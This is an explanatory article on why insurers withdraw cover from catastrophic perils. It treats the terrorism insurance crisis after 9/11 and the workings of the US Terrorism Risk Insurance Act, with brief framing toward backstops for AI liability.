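# Government reinsurance after 9/11 and COVID-19, and what it suggests for catastrophic AI liability

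## Why insurers abandon some perils

Under government reinsurance, a state promises to pay part of the losses that private insurers have agreed to cover, usually for one kind of disaster. Several countries created such schemes after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers stopped covering terrorism. Insurers and legislators proposed similar schemes for pandemics after COVID-19 shut businesses in 2020. In 2026 dozens of American insurers applied to exclude AI losses from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop, under which the government would pay part of insured losses above what private insurers bear.

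All of these proposals start from insurers refusing to cover a peril, the industry's term for a cause of loss such as fire, terrorism or disease. Insurers earn money by taking on risk, so a refusal needs explaining.

### How an insurer pays its claims

An insurance policy is a contract in which the customer pays a premium and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses if they happen within a set period, typically a year. *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) breaks an adequate premium into four parts: the expected average loss, a margin for fluctuations around that average, a margin for error in estimating it, and expenses. Premiums have to cover claims over the long run, but they may fall short in a bad year. The insurer then draws on its capital, which is the money its owners have put into the business or left in it.

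Holding capital is expensive, partly because its owners want a return. *Should the Government Provide Insurance for Catastrophes?* (Cummins, 2005) also lists taxes on dividends, regulation and the cost of keeping managers in line. Insurers therefore accept a small chance of insolvency and hold capital to match. European and British solvency rules require them to hold enough to limit that chance to 1 in 200 in any one year.

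Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance, which spreads a loss over a group of companies so that no single one carries too much of it (McIsaac and Babbel, *The World Bank Primer on Reinsurance*). Under a common type of contract, called excess-of-loss, the insurer might pay the first 20 million of claims from any one event, and the reinsurer the next 80 million. The insurer's share is called its retention. Cutler and Zeckhauser find that this type of contract splits losses best when one company knows more than the other about how likely a loss is, but both know equally well how big it would be. Reinsurers also buy reinsurance, which is called retrocession. A peril's capacity is the total that all these firms will put at risk on it, and it can vanish quickly because most reinsurance contracts last a year.

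Baruch Berliner, who worked for the reinsurer Swiss Re, saw an apparent paradox in how an insurer takes on other people's uncertainties and has to create stability from them. It does this by holding many risks that are largely unrelated to one another. But in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (1984), Berliner also thought this method had a limit, because there are only so many companies to pass a risk to, and at some point another transfer costs more than it saves.

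### Listed perils and "all risks"

Some property policies cover only the perils they list. The basic American form for commercial property lists eleven, including fire, lightning, windstorms, riots, vandalism, leaking sprinklers and volcanoes, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Causes-of-Loss Forms*.

The other way is to cover "all risks" (American forms also use the terms "special" and "open perils"). Such a policy covers physical loss from any cause that it does not exclude. American Law Reports' *Construction and Application of Fortuitous Event Provision of All Risk Insurance* (2025), a legal annotation, sets out one general condition, that the loss must be fortuitous, or a matter of chance. The policy therefore does not cover damage that was almost certain to happen because of the nature of the property, such as iron rusting. All-risks policies are newer than fire and listed-peril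 policies, according to The Brief (2014), an American Bar Association magazine, and their cover is broader.

A listed-peril policy covers only the causes of loss it names, while an all-risks policy covers any cause it does not exclude, including those its drafters never thought of. An all-risks policy therefore covers losses from new inventions, diseases and methods of attack until someone writes an exclusion, which is wording that removes a named peril from cover.

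Premiums seldom reflect causes of loss that have never produced a claim, because underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price, work largely from past claims. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British insurers, encountered this problem with cyberattacks. In *Cyber insurance underwriting risk* (2017), it distinguished policies that explicitly include cyber losses from policies that neither include nor exclude them, which insurers call "silent" cover. Even a policy that covers only listed perils can contain silent cover, since a policy against fire will normally pay for a fire that a hacker starts by overheating a machine. Liability policies, which pay damages the customer owes to other people, can also contain it, because they often apply regardless of which technology caused the harm.

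An insurer can reasonably include a margin for the unexpected in all-risks policies, which customers choose precisely because they cannot list every risk themselves. But nobody can tell whether that margin is enough until someone has estimated the exposure. To address this, Out-Law News reported, the PRA required insurers' boards to confirm that premiums or other measures were sufficient for both silent and explicit cyber claims, and to test their companies against losses as rare as 1 in 200 years.

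### Ten thousand policies

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance each year of a 100,000 loss. It should expect 100 claims a year, costing 10 million in total, or 1,000 per customer. The expected cost is the same whether or not the losses are correlated.

Suppose first that the claims are independent, like kitchen fires in houses scattered across a country. The number of claims will then rarely be far from 100. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or almost 10 claims, which cost about 1 million. Claims in a 1-in-200 year total about 13 million, of which premiums cover 10 million and capital has to cover the other 3 million. If the owners want an 8 per cent annual return on their capital, this adds only 24 to each customer's 1,000 premium, expenses aside.

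Now suppose that a single cause strikes either every policyholder or none. The expected cost is still 10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, on average, and 1 billion in the other. To survive a 1-in-200 year, it needs the whole billion. Premiums for expected losses supply 10 million. The other 990 million is capital that costs 8 per cent, or about 79 million a year, which adds about 7,900 to each customer's original premium of 1,000. Many people would rather accept a 1 per cent chance of losing 100,000 than pay nearly 9,000 a year to insure against it.

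Real perils lie somewhere between these extremes, and a surprisingly weak connection does most of the damage. In the model that Cummins uses, an insurer with independent losses needs capital per policy of

z × σ / √N

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, N is the number of policies, and z is a multiplier that rises as the insurer accepts a smaller chance of insolvency. As N grows, the figure shrinks towards zero. This is what pooling achieves. When losses move together, it shrinks only as far as z × √c, where c is the average covariance between policies (a measure of how strongly their losses move together), and no number of new customers will push it lower. With the 10,000 policies above, a correlation of only 0.01 between each pair raises the standard deviation of the total from about 1 million to about 10 million.

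### Berliner's test

Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks* gives nine criteria for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones. Researchers have since applied them to terrorism and climate risks, and recently to generative AI. The table puts the criteria in plain words, following Biener and Eling's summary except where they say they changed Berliner's original.

| Group | Criterion | What must hold |
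|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness | Losses happen by chance, independently of one another, at a rate the insurer can estimate |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst single event |
| Actuarial | Average loss | A typical event costs a moderate amount |
| Actuarial | Frequency | Losses happen often enough |
| Actuarial | Information | Customers do not know far more than the insurer about their own risk, or take much less care once they have cover |
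| Market | Premium | The price gives an adequate return on capital and customers can still afford it |
| Market | Cover limits | The most the policy will pay is acceptable to both sides |
| Societal | Public policy | The cover fits society's values and does not, for example, encourage crime |
| Societal | Law | The law allows insurers to sell the cover |

Berliner's frequency criterion looks odd, and Biener and Eling replaced it. They argue that insurers need a large number of customers, and that very frequent losses are hard to insure because handling the claims costs more than the cover is worth. Berliner's criterion still has some merit, because insurers have to guess at the risk of rare losses without the data that frequent losses generate.

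The nine criteria are useful as a checklist but less useful for deciding whether a risk is insurable, because most are matters of degree and the list doesn't specify how many failures make a risk uninsurable. Catastrophes violate nearly all the standard conditions to some extent, as Cummins observes, yet insurers sell hurricane cover. A peril may also pass every actuarial test at a premium that no buyer will pay.

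### Too large, correlated or unknown

The randomness criterion also combines two separate problems, dependence and unpredictability. People who call a peril "uninsurable" often confuse these with each other and with the size of the potential loss. It is useful to separate the three because each has its own remedy.

A loss can be too large for one insurer but well understood and unconnected with other losses. The loss of a communications satellite at launch is an example. Dozens of insurers and reinsurers divide the risk, each taking a few per cent, so a failed launch hurts none of them badly.

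Correlated losses may each be quite small, and none of the 100,000 losses in the example would be a problem on its own. Insurers can manage such losses by pooling them with risks that don't share the same cause. Tornadoes in the American Midwest are independent of tornadoes in Australia, so a reinsurer can cover both, and Cummins calls such risks "globally insurable". Pooling stops working when the same cause produces losses everywhere at once, or when one region's losses exceed the industry's capital. Cummins cites an estimate from the late 1990s that American insurers could pay more than 90 per cent of the losses from a $100 billion catastrophe, but that about 140 of them would fail.

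Catastrophe bonds draw on securities markets, which are far bigger than the insurance industry. Investors earn a high return but lose their money if the disaster happens. The bonds have been expensive to issue, with a median extra return to investors of 6.77 times the expected loss on those sold between 1997 and early 2000. Even investors worldwide might be unable to cover a severe Tokyo earthquake, which modellers in 1995 thought could cost 2.1 to 3.3 trillion dollars.

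A peril can be hard to insure if its probability is unknown, even when losses are small and independent. Suppose the insurer of the 10,000 separate kitchens does not know whether the yearly chance of a fire is 0.5 or 1.5 per cent and thinks the two equally likely. The expected cost is still 10 million, but the 1-in-200 year now costs about 18 million instead of 13 million, because an insurer that underestimates the risk does so on every policy at once. Experiments with professional underwriters suggest that they charge extra for this uncertainty. A few years of claims would show which figure is right, but experience helps only if claims are reasonably frequent and the underlying rate is stable. Cummins argues that if the rate shifts markedly within a year or two, insurers cannot estimate the premium or the capital they need.

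A government can help cover losses that are too large or too correlated for insurers, because it can borrow after a disaster and spread the cost over many years of taxes. Insured catastrophe losses around the turn of the century were roughly 0.1 per cent of world output a year, which was a heavy burden for insurers but small relative to whole economies. Governments are not generally better than insurers at estimating probabilities, so a state that takes over a peril nobody can price will usually be guessing at the risk too.

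### From silent cover to a call for the state

Together, these pieces suggest that insurers first provide silent cover for a peril they have not priced, until a surprise loss reveals the exposure. They then exclude the peril at renewal, and customers, lenders and the insurers themselves ask the government to step in.

After an unexpected loss, many insurers stop covering a peril instead of revising their estimate of the risk and charging more. Gron and Sykes (2002), in the magazine *Regulation*, explain why. The loss uses up capital and raises the insurer's estimate of what it may owe on policies it has already sold, so it has more exposure to the peril than it wants and less capital to cover it. New capital is expensive at that moment because outside investors cannot easily tell an insurer with good new business from one that is hiding old losses. Reinsurers are usually in the same position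 and cannot take on the excess exposure. The insurer therefore reduces its exposure by letting policies expire and not renewing the cover.

On this account, much of the shortage should be temporary, because high prices rebuild capital and attract new investors while insurers reduce their unwanted exposure. Gron and Sykes warn that a government that steps in meanwhile may find it hard to leave, and may crowd out private insurers with subsidised cover. They also expect recovery to take longer in liability insurance, where claims can surface years after the policy ends. The American liability insurance crisis of the 1980s did last considerably longer than the shortage of catastrophe reinsurance in the early 1990s.

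Not every state scheme begins with a surprise. *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes* (Schernberg, 2026) compared fourteen of them for the Geneva Association, an insurers' research body. A costly disaster was often the catalyst, but Australia's cyclone pool followed years of rising prices, and some other schemes arose because few people had bought insurance and governments had tired of paying for relief.

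How long private insurers stay away therefore helps show why they left. If cover returns at an affordable price within a few years, they were probably short of capital. If they stay away after rebuilding their capital, the more likely reason is that losses are correlated or that insurers don't understand the risk, and waiting will not make losses less correlated.

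## The September 11 attacks and the withdrawal of terrorism cover

Before 11 September 2001, most American businesses had insurance against terrorism. Insurers normally included it in commercial policies at no extra cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Hemenway explains in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (2026) that some policies mentioned terrorism, while others covered it without mentioning it. In *Terrorism Insurance* (2001), published six weeks after the attacks, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, called the cover a "normal feature" of insurance contracts.

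Insurers had received some warning. They paid $510 million after terrorists exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center in 1993, and $125 million after the Oklahoma City bombing two years later, according to *September 11, 2001* (2002) by Robert Hartwig, then chief economist of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body. Yet when the towers needed new insurance in 2001, their insurers did not exclude terrorism. The investor Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owns large insurers and reinsurers, later called covering terrorism for little or nothing "foolish" and "a huge mistake".

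The practice relied on past attacks as a guide to how bad an attack could be, which was a mistake. It was not so foolish judged by past claims alone, because the two American bombings had cost insurers a combined $635 million, which is very little when spread over every commercial policy in the country.

Nearly all commercial property policies excluded war, and President Bush called the attacks acts of war. Hartwig writes that some insurers seemed to quietly wonder whether they could refuse claims on that ground. They soon concluded that courts would probably reject the argument, partly because the United States was not formally at war when the attacks occurred.

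### A loss across many kinds of policy

The attacks cost insurers about $32.5 billion, according to Hartwig and Wilkinson (2011) in *Terrorism Risk*. The US Treasury Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts the total at about $59 billion in 2024 prices. Before the attacks, the costliest insured catastrophe was Hurricane Andrew in 1992, at $16 billion.

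| Type of insurance | Loss in 2001 prices ($bn) | In 2024 prices, scaled to the Treasury's total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Business interruption | 11.0 | 20 |
| Property other than the World Trade Center | 6.0 | 11 |
| Liability, except aviation | 4.0 | 7 |
| World Trade Center property | 3.6 | 7 |
| Aviation liability | 3.5 | 6 |
| Workers' compensation | 1.8 | 3 |
| Life | 1.0 | 2 |
| Event cancellation | 1.0 | 2 |
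| Aircraft | 0.5 | 1 |

Business interruption cover, which replaces income lost while a business cannot trade normally, cost insurers more than all the property destroyed in the attacks. The attacks also caused the first catastrophic losses in life insurance and in workers' compensation, which pays employees who are hurt at work. An insurer might have covered an airline's liability, a landlord's building and the staff of a bank on the ninetieth floor, believing that these risks were unrelated, and then received claims on all three on the same morning.

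According to the Treasury, reinsurers reimbursed insurers for about two-thirds of the loss. PropertyCasualty360's *NU Compiles 9/11 Losses* (2002) added up companies' own disclosures and found nearly the same split, with reinsurers reporting 69 per cent of the losses.

This spreading worked well. By July 2002, 119 insurers and reinsurers around the world had announced that they were exposed to the attacks, and the largest companies had generally taken the heaviest losses. Hartwig found that no primary insurer (one that sells policies to the public) had failed. One reinsurer, the Japanese company Taisei, had failed after taking on too much aviation risk. It also faced claims from an unrelated airliner crash in New York in November 2001.

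### One occurrence or two

It took almost six years to settle how much insurers owed for the towers themselves. Developer Larry Silverstein's company had leased the World Trade Center for 99 years in the summer of 2001 and bought about $3.5 billion of property insurance from some two dozen insurers. That limit applied to each "occurrence", and the destruction cost far more. The insurers owed up to $3.5 billion if the two plane crashes counted as one occurrence, or up to $7 billion if they counted as two.

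Insurance lawyers call this a question of aggregation, which means treating many losses as one event when applying a policy's limits and retentions. Aggregation can benefit either the customer or the insurer, depending on the size of the losses. Suppose a policy pays up to 100 million per occurrence after the customer bears the first 10 million. If two fires each do 40 million of damage, the customer receives 70 million for one occurrence but only 60 million for two, because it bears the first 10 million twice. If each fire does 200 million of damage, the customer receives 100 million for one occurrence and 200 million for two.

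Silverstein's broker, Willis, drafted its WilProp policy form with smaller losses in mind. The form treated all losses from "one series of similar causes" as a single occurrence. In *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC* (2006), the appeal judge John Walker pointed out the "perverse effect" that wording meant to help the customer now helped the insurers.

But it was unclear who had agreed to that wording. All but one of the insurers had issued only binders, which are temporary contracts that apply until the parties finish negotiating, and the binders did not define "occurrence". Swiss Re, which had the largest share at $877.5 million, sued in October 2001 for a ruling that there had been one loss. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), the appeal court ruled that the attacks were one occurrence under the WilProp form.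 It also ruled that where an insurer had used a form that did not define the term, a jury would have to decide what the parties had intended.

In spring 2004, a jury found that nine insurers and twenty syndicates at Lloyd's of London had agreed to the WilProp form and so owed for one occurrence. In December, a second jury found that nine other insurers owed for two. The appeal court upheld both verdicts in 2006, reasoning that the forms served different interests and "not surprisingly, yielded different results", as Claims Journal (2006) reported.

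The second verdict was worth up to $1.1 billion to Silverstein, according to *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision* (Pasich, 2005). It raised the most he could collect to $4.68 billion. Seven insurers settled the outstanding claims for $2 billion in May 2007, after the two sides had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the litigation, Claims Journal (2007) reported. *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11* (Lynch, 2026), a history published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, puts the final total at $4.55 billion.

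Although people around the world watched the attacks, the insurers and their customer could not agree on how many events had happened. Any reinsurer or government that promises to pay losses above a set amount per event takes on the same uncertainty.

### Reinsurers leave first

Insurers had shown they could pay for an attack of this size, but they then stopped covering terrorism, partly because they were short of capital. American property and casualty insurers lost $7 billion in 2001, their first annual loss since at least 1975, and Lynch reports that commercial insurance prices rose by around 20 per cent.

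GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* testimony (2002) reports that insurers refused to cover terrorism because they believed they could not estimate how often attacks would happen or how large they would be. There were few past claims to go on, terrorists choose their targets and can change their methods, and no one knew whether more attacks were coming. A shortage of capital does not explain why insurers refused terrorism cover but kept selling fire cover at higher prices.

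Reinsurers could act quickly because regulators largely don't regulate their contracts. Many of those contracts came up for renewal on 1 January 2002, and Hartwig found that virtually all reinsurers excluded terrorism when they renewed. Primary insurers usually needed permission from state regulators to change their policies. According to Webel's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2022), 45 states had by early 2002 approved a terrorism exclusion drafted by the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording.

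GAO's Richard Hillman said the risk was moving from reinsurers to primary insurers and then to their customers, PropertyCasualty360's *Lack Of Terrorism Cover Lamented* (2002) reported. Stadiums and landmarks had particular trouble finding cover. A few insurers still sold it at high prices. Berkshire Hathaway, among the first to do so, charged a sizeable premium and set tight limits on what it would pay.

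Some insurers could not pass the terrorism risk back to their customers. State laws require workers' compensation insurers to pay for injuries at work whatever the cause, with no upper limit, so these insurers could not exclude terrorism even after their reinsurers had. They could charge more or turn away employers with thousands of people in one building. Lynch notes that fire insurers had a similar problem, because more than half the states relied on a decades-old standard policy whose permitted exclusions did not include terrorism.

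### How much harm the gap did

This gap in cover lasted until November 2002, when Congress created a federal backstop through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Supporters had argued that the gap was stifling construction, because lenders usually require borrowers to insure their buildings. Opponents thought this claim was exaggerated.

In *New JEC Study Analyzes Scarcity and Cost of Terrorism Insurance* (2002), Congress's Joint Economic Committee announced that the lack of cover was already stopping major property deals across the country. Insurance Journal (2002) repeated some of the Committee's examples. A New York bank had held up a 30-storey residential building, and a $300 million residential deal had collapsed because terrorism insurance alone would have cost $6 million. Cover was available for the second deal, at 2 per cent of its value, but the buyer did not think it worth the price.

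The most quoted figure came from the Real Estate Roundtable, which represents large property owners. Its September 2002 survey found that a scarcity of terrorism insurance had stalled or cancelled $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states. The Roundtable's members stood to gain from a backstop, and such a survey cannot easily separate projects stopped by a lack of insurance from those a weak economy would have stopped anyway. That same month, the rating agency Moody's downgraded $4.5 billion of securities backed by commercial mortgages because the buildings lacked terrorism cover. Moody's had less reason to exaggerate, but a downgrade reflects a higher risk to lenders and does not show that construction stopped.

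Robert Hunter of the Consumer Federation of America disputed this whole account, writing that banks were lending freely and that most large businesses had found cover. Webel cites other evidence supporting Hunter, including a July 2002 Wall Street Journal report that famous office buildings were in demand despite worries about insurance.

The best test of whether the gap held back construction is whether building picked up once the new law restored cover. The Congressional Budget Office looked for such a recovery in 2005. It found "little measurable effect" on office construction, construction jobs or large banks' construction lending, though it cautioned that other economic changes might have hidden one. National totals could also miss serious trouble in Manhattan. On this evidence, the gap stopped some projects in places that looked like targets but probably did little damage to the national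 economy.

Construction figures also do not show what would have happened after a second attack. Businesses without cover would have paid for the damage themselves or turned to the government. Hillman (2002) warned Congress about this growing exposure in *Terrorism Insurance*.

### The airlines lose their war cover

Airlines were affected sooner. Aviation liability policies normally excluded war and terrorism, but insurers sold that cover back for a small extra premium and could cancel it at seven days' notice. They gave notice on 17 September 2001. From 24 September, airlines could buy only $50 million of third-party war and terrorism cover, for injury to people and damage to property outside the aircraft. Insurers charged $1.25 per passenger for it.

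Many airlines had carried cover of $1 billion or more. Their leases and loans often required far more than $50 million, so without replacement cover they might have had to ground their aircraft. Unlike in property insurance, no state regulator had to approve a new exclusion, and governments had one week to act.

In the United States, Congress passed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, which President Bush signed on 22 September. It expanded an existing federal war-risk insurance programme for airlines, and the Federal Aviation Administration began selling cover above the $50 million that private insurers offered. For attacks in the next 180 days, the Act also allowed the government to cap an airline's liability to third parties at $100 million and pay the rest itself.

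The British government also stepped in within days. It used a specially created insurer, Troika, to back third-party war cover for airlines and airports above the $50 million that commercial insurers would provide. Private insurers gradually offered higher limits, and Britain closed its scheme in 2002. The American programme sold cover until 2014. Gron and Sykes's warning that governments find it hard to leave an insurance market fits the American case much better than the British one.

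### A cap on liability and a fund for victims

Those measures dealt with future attacks, but American Airlines and United Airlines also faced potentially ruinous claims over the September 11 attacks. Airlines were responsible for screening passengers in 2001, so bereaved families, injured survivors and the owners of wrecked buildings could argue that careless screening had let the hijackers aboard. An official later told the federal 9/11 Commission that airlines had put great pressure on regulators to control security costs.

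The airlines had roughly $1.5 billion of liability insurance for each aircraft. The damage around the World Trade Center alone came to many times that. If courts had found them negligent, the airlines would have been judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay, for much of the damages. Creditors and lessors might have abandoned them long before any verdict.

The same Act of September 2001 limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to the insurance they already had and sent every lawsuit to one federal court in Manhattan. Two months later Congress gave similar protection to aircraft manufacturers, airport owners and those with a property interest in the World Trade Center. Congress also limited New York City's liability to the city's insurance or $350 million, whichever was greater.

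With only a cap, victims would have had to compete for a fixed sum and would have borne most of the cost of the protection. Congress therefore created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund in the same Act and put no limit on its total spending. The Fund was no-fault, so claimants had to show that the attacks had injured them or killed their relative, but not that anyone had been negligent.

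Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the Fund, based each award on lost earnings and a standard amount for suffering. For a death, the standard amount was $250,000, plus $100,000 for a surviving spouse and for each dependant. He then subtracted life insurance, pensions and similar benefits, as the Act required, but did not subtract charitable gifts. High earners' families tended to receive more, unless the victims had a lot of life insurance.

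In return, claimants gave up the right to sue the airlines or almost anyone else for damages over the attacks. They could still sue the terrorists and those who had knowingly helped them. The waiver took effect when they filed a claim, before they knew how much the Fund would pay.

About 97 per cent of the families of those killed chose the Fund. The alternative was to spend years in litigation and prove negligence, and the airlines' liability was capped. The Fund paid about $7 billion on 2,880 death claims and 2,680 injury claims. Awards for deaths averaged a little over $2 million and ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million.

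Taxpayers bore the whole cost, and neither the airlines nor their insurers contributed. The cap protected the airlines' owners and lenders, while the Fund mainly relieved insurers, who would otherwise have faced many more claims within the cap. The Insurance Information Institute's figures indicate the size of this relief. Its first estimate of the insured loss was $40.2 billion, including $10 billion for liability outside aviation, according to EHS Today's *9/11 and Insurance*. The Institute later cut the total because most victims had gone to the Fund instead of the courts, as Liability Risk and Insurance reported in *Lower estimate of September 11 losses*. By 2011 its figure for liability outside aviation had fallen by $6 billion, to $4 billion. The Fund may not explain all of that fall, since the first figure was highly uncertain. The consulting firm Tillinghast-Towers Perrin had put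 these costs anywhere from $5 billion to $20 billion.

The families of fewer than a hundred victims sued instead. All of them settled, the last in 2011. Insurers that had paid for damaged property also sued the airlines and security companies to recover their money, and accepted $1.2 billion in 2010. No court decided whether the airlines had been negligent, so other airlines never learned what standard of screening the law had required. This is a serious drawback if liability is meant to make companies take more care.

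Unfinished paperwork also caused trouble with liability insurance. The companies that leased the towers fought their liability insurers over who would pay the companies' defense lawyers. Judge Hellerstein, the trial judge, described the dispute in his opinion in *In re September 11th Liability Insurance Coverage Cases*.

New York City and its contractors could buy very little private liability insurance for the clean-up, so Congress provided about $1 billion for a special insurer to cover them. Thousands of clean-up workers later said the dust had made them ill. In March 2010 the city and the workers' lawyers announced a settlement of up to $657.5 million for about 10,000 workers, and they raised the amount a few months later after the judge objected.

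The Fund was after-the-event relief, which a government decides on after a disaster without having promised it or collected money for it in advance. It let Congress act within eleven days and pay people whom insurance might never have reached. But nobody had budgeted for it, and it gave victims of other attacks no claim to the same treatment; the families of those killed in Oklahoma City received nothing comparable. The commitment also grew beyond $7 billion. Congress reopened the Fund in 2011 for people who had become ill from the dust, and in 2019 extended the deadline for claims to 2090.

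## The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

President Bush signed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act on 26 November 2002. It set out in advance how insurers, the government and commercial policyholders would divide the cost of the next catastrophe, whereas the Victim Compensation Fund had paid for one after it happened. Congress meant the Act to last three years, while insurers rebuilt their capital and learned to price terrorism. Congress has since renewed it four times, and in 2026 was working on a fifth renewal.

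The Treasury runs the programme, and its Federal Insurance Office reports to Congress on it every two years. Most of the figures here on how the programme works now come from the June 2026 report.

### The duty to offer cover

The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with most commercial property and liability policies, and with workers' compensation. This cover must have much the same limits and conditions as the rest of the policy. If a business insures a warehouse for $50 million against fire, its insurer must also offer $50 million of cover against terrorism. The insurer sets the price, subject to state rules on rates. The business may refuse the offer, and the two sides can then negotiate narrower cover. The programme excludes home insurance and professional liability insurance, and reinsurers do not have to cover terrorism.

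The Act required insurers to offer terrorism cover in return for federal support. It cancelled the terrorism exclusions they had written since the attacks, although an insurer could restore one if the customer would not pay for the cover. Insurers cannot leave the programme while they sell eligible policies, but they can limit their exposure by charging a high price or declining to insure a building at all.

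### Certification

The Treasury pays only for losses from acts that its Secretary has certified as terrorism after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The act must be violent or dangerous and must cause damage in the United States or, in some cases, to American aircraft, ships or missions abroad. The people behind it must have been trying to coerce the American public or to influence the government by coercion.

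The Secretary cannot certify an act that causes less than $5 million of property and casualty losses. Under a 2021 rule, that total includes losses that policyholders bear because of deductibles or exclusions, since the total is meant to measure the size of the event. The Secretary also cannot certify an act committed in the course of a war that Congress has declared, except for workers' compensation claims.

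No Treasury Secretary has ever certified an act of terrorism under the programme. The best-known candidate was the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, in which two brothers killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called it an act of terror, but the Treasury never announced a decision on certification. Most of the insured cost was medical treatment, which the programme does not cover, and the commercial property and liability claims appear to have stayed below $5 million.

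The Treasury Secretary's delay in deciding whether to certify the Boston Marathon bombing as an act of terrorism mattered more to nearby businesses than to the Treasury. Many policies excluded only certified acts, so a shop that had declined terrorism cover could still claim under its ordinary policy if the Secretary did not certify the bombing. Until the Secretary decided, neither the shop nor its insurer could be sure which terms applied, and the Act set no deadline. When Congress renewed the Act in 2015, it required the Treasury to study the certification process and write rules for its timing.

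### How insurers and the Treasury share a loss

The Treasury pays nothing until the industry's insured losses from certified acts reach $200 million in a calendar year, a threshold called the programme trigger. Each insurer must also bear a deductible equal to 20 per cent of the premiums it earned on eligible policies in the previous year. This includes the whole premium on those policies, even the part that pays for fire or storm cover. Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20 per cent.

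For an insurer with eligible premiums P and terrorism losses L, where L is more than 0.2P, the split is:

Treasury pays 0.8 × (L − 0.2P)

Insurer bears 0.2P + 0.2 × (L − 0.2P)

Suppose an insurer earned $2 billion of eligible premiums last year and loses $1.4 billion in a certified attack. Its deductible is $400 million, which leaves $1 billion. The Treasury pays $800 million of that and the insurer pays $200 million, so the insurer bears $600 million in all. It may have bought private reinsurance to cover part of that $600 million.

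Because of the trigger, a small insurer can receive less than this formula provides. An insurer with $100 million of premiums has a deductible of $20 million. If it loses $60 million in an attack that costs the whole industry $150 million, it receives nothing, because the industry's losses are below the trigger. The Treasury found that a significant number of small insurers could have losses above their deductibles in an attack that doesn't reach the trigger, and have no private reinsurance for those losses.

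### Paying the Treasury back

The government charges insurers no premium for this protection. Instead, it recovers its payments after an attack through a surcharge on commercial policies, a process called recoupment. Every customer with an eligible policy pays the surcharge, including those who declined terrorism cover and those whose insurer received no federal money.

The amount the Treasury must recover depends on the industry retention, which it sets each year at the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over the previous three years. For 2026 it is $58.7 billion. If the industry's total insured losses are below that figure, the Treasury must recover 140 per cent of what it paid, within periods set by the Act. In the example, it pays $800 million and collects $1.12 billion. Collecting that in a single year would require a surcharge of about a third of one per cent on the $327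 billion of eligible premiums that insurers earned in 2025.

For an attack of this size, the government is closer to a lender than an insurer. It supplies cash when insurers need it, and businesses across the country repay much more than it supplied.

After a bigger attack, taxpayers may bear some of the cost, because the Treasury must recover only the difference between the industry retention and the losses insurers have borne themselves, again at 140 per cent. It can choose whether to recover the rest of its payments.

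### Losses above $100 billion

The Act also caps the combined payments of insurers and the government at $100 billion a year. If losses exceed the cap, an insurer that has met its deductible owes nothing for the excess, and the Treasury decides what proportion of each claim insurers pay.

In a hypothetical attack, insurers with combined deductibles of $40 billion suffer $150 billion of insured losses, and each insurer loses more than its deductible.

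| Who bears it | How much ($bn) | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 52 | Deductibles of 40, plus 20 per cent of the next 60 |
| Treasury, at first | 48 | 80 per cent of the same 60 |
| Policyholders with claims | 50 | Losses above the cap |

Claimants would receive about two-thirds of their insured losses. Insurers would pay $52 billion, which is $6.7 billion less than the industry retention, so the Treasury would have to recover 140 per cent of that difference, or about $9.4 billion. A future Treasury Secretary would decide whether businesses or taxpayers paid for the other $41.3 billion of the federal payments.

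The cap protects insurers from ruin and limits the government's commitment, but it cuts claim payments in the disasters that are hardest to insure against. Congress would no doubt face demands to cover the unpaid $50 billion. The Act does not settle how Congress would respond, so relief after the event remains part of the system for the largest attacks.

### Four renewals and a lapse

At each of the Act's first three renewals, Congress shifted more of the loss to insurers or otherwise narrowed the terms of federal help. The exception was the 2007 decision to include domestic terrorism. The original Act covered only attacks on behalf of foreign people or interests.

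| Law | Expiry (end of year) | Deductible | Federal share above it | Programme trigger | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2005 | 7%, rising to 15% | 90% | None | |
| 2005 | 2007 | 17.5%, then 20% | 90%, then 85% | $50m, then $100m | Dropped commercial car insurance, professional liability and some other types |
| 2007 | 2014 | 20% | 85% | $100m | Added domestic terrorism; set mandatory recoupment at 133% |
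| 2015 | 2020 | 20% | 85%, falling to 80% | $100m, rising to $200m | Raised mandatory recoupment to 140% |
| 2019 | 2027 | 20% | 80% | $200m | Kept the loss-sharing terms |

Under the 2003 terms, the insurer in the earlier example would have had a deductible of $140 million. It would have borne $266 million of its $1.4 billion loss, and the Treasury would have paid the remaining $1.134 billion. By 2020, the insurer's share of the same loss had more than doubled, to $600 million.

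Growth in the insurance market has continued this shift without any new law. Deductibles are a percentage of premiums, so they rise whenever premiums do. This alone raised the industry retention from $48.5 billion in 2024 to $58.7 billion in 2026. The Treasury says it has seen no disruption from these changes, which suggests the early terms were more generous than insurers needed. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, warned the Treasury that much higher deductibles would turn terrorism cover into a "bet the company" risk for all but the largest insurers.

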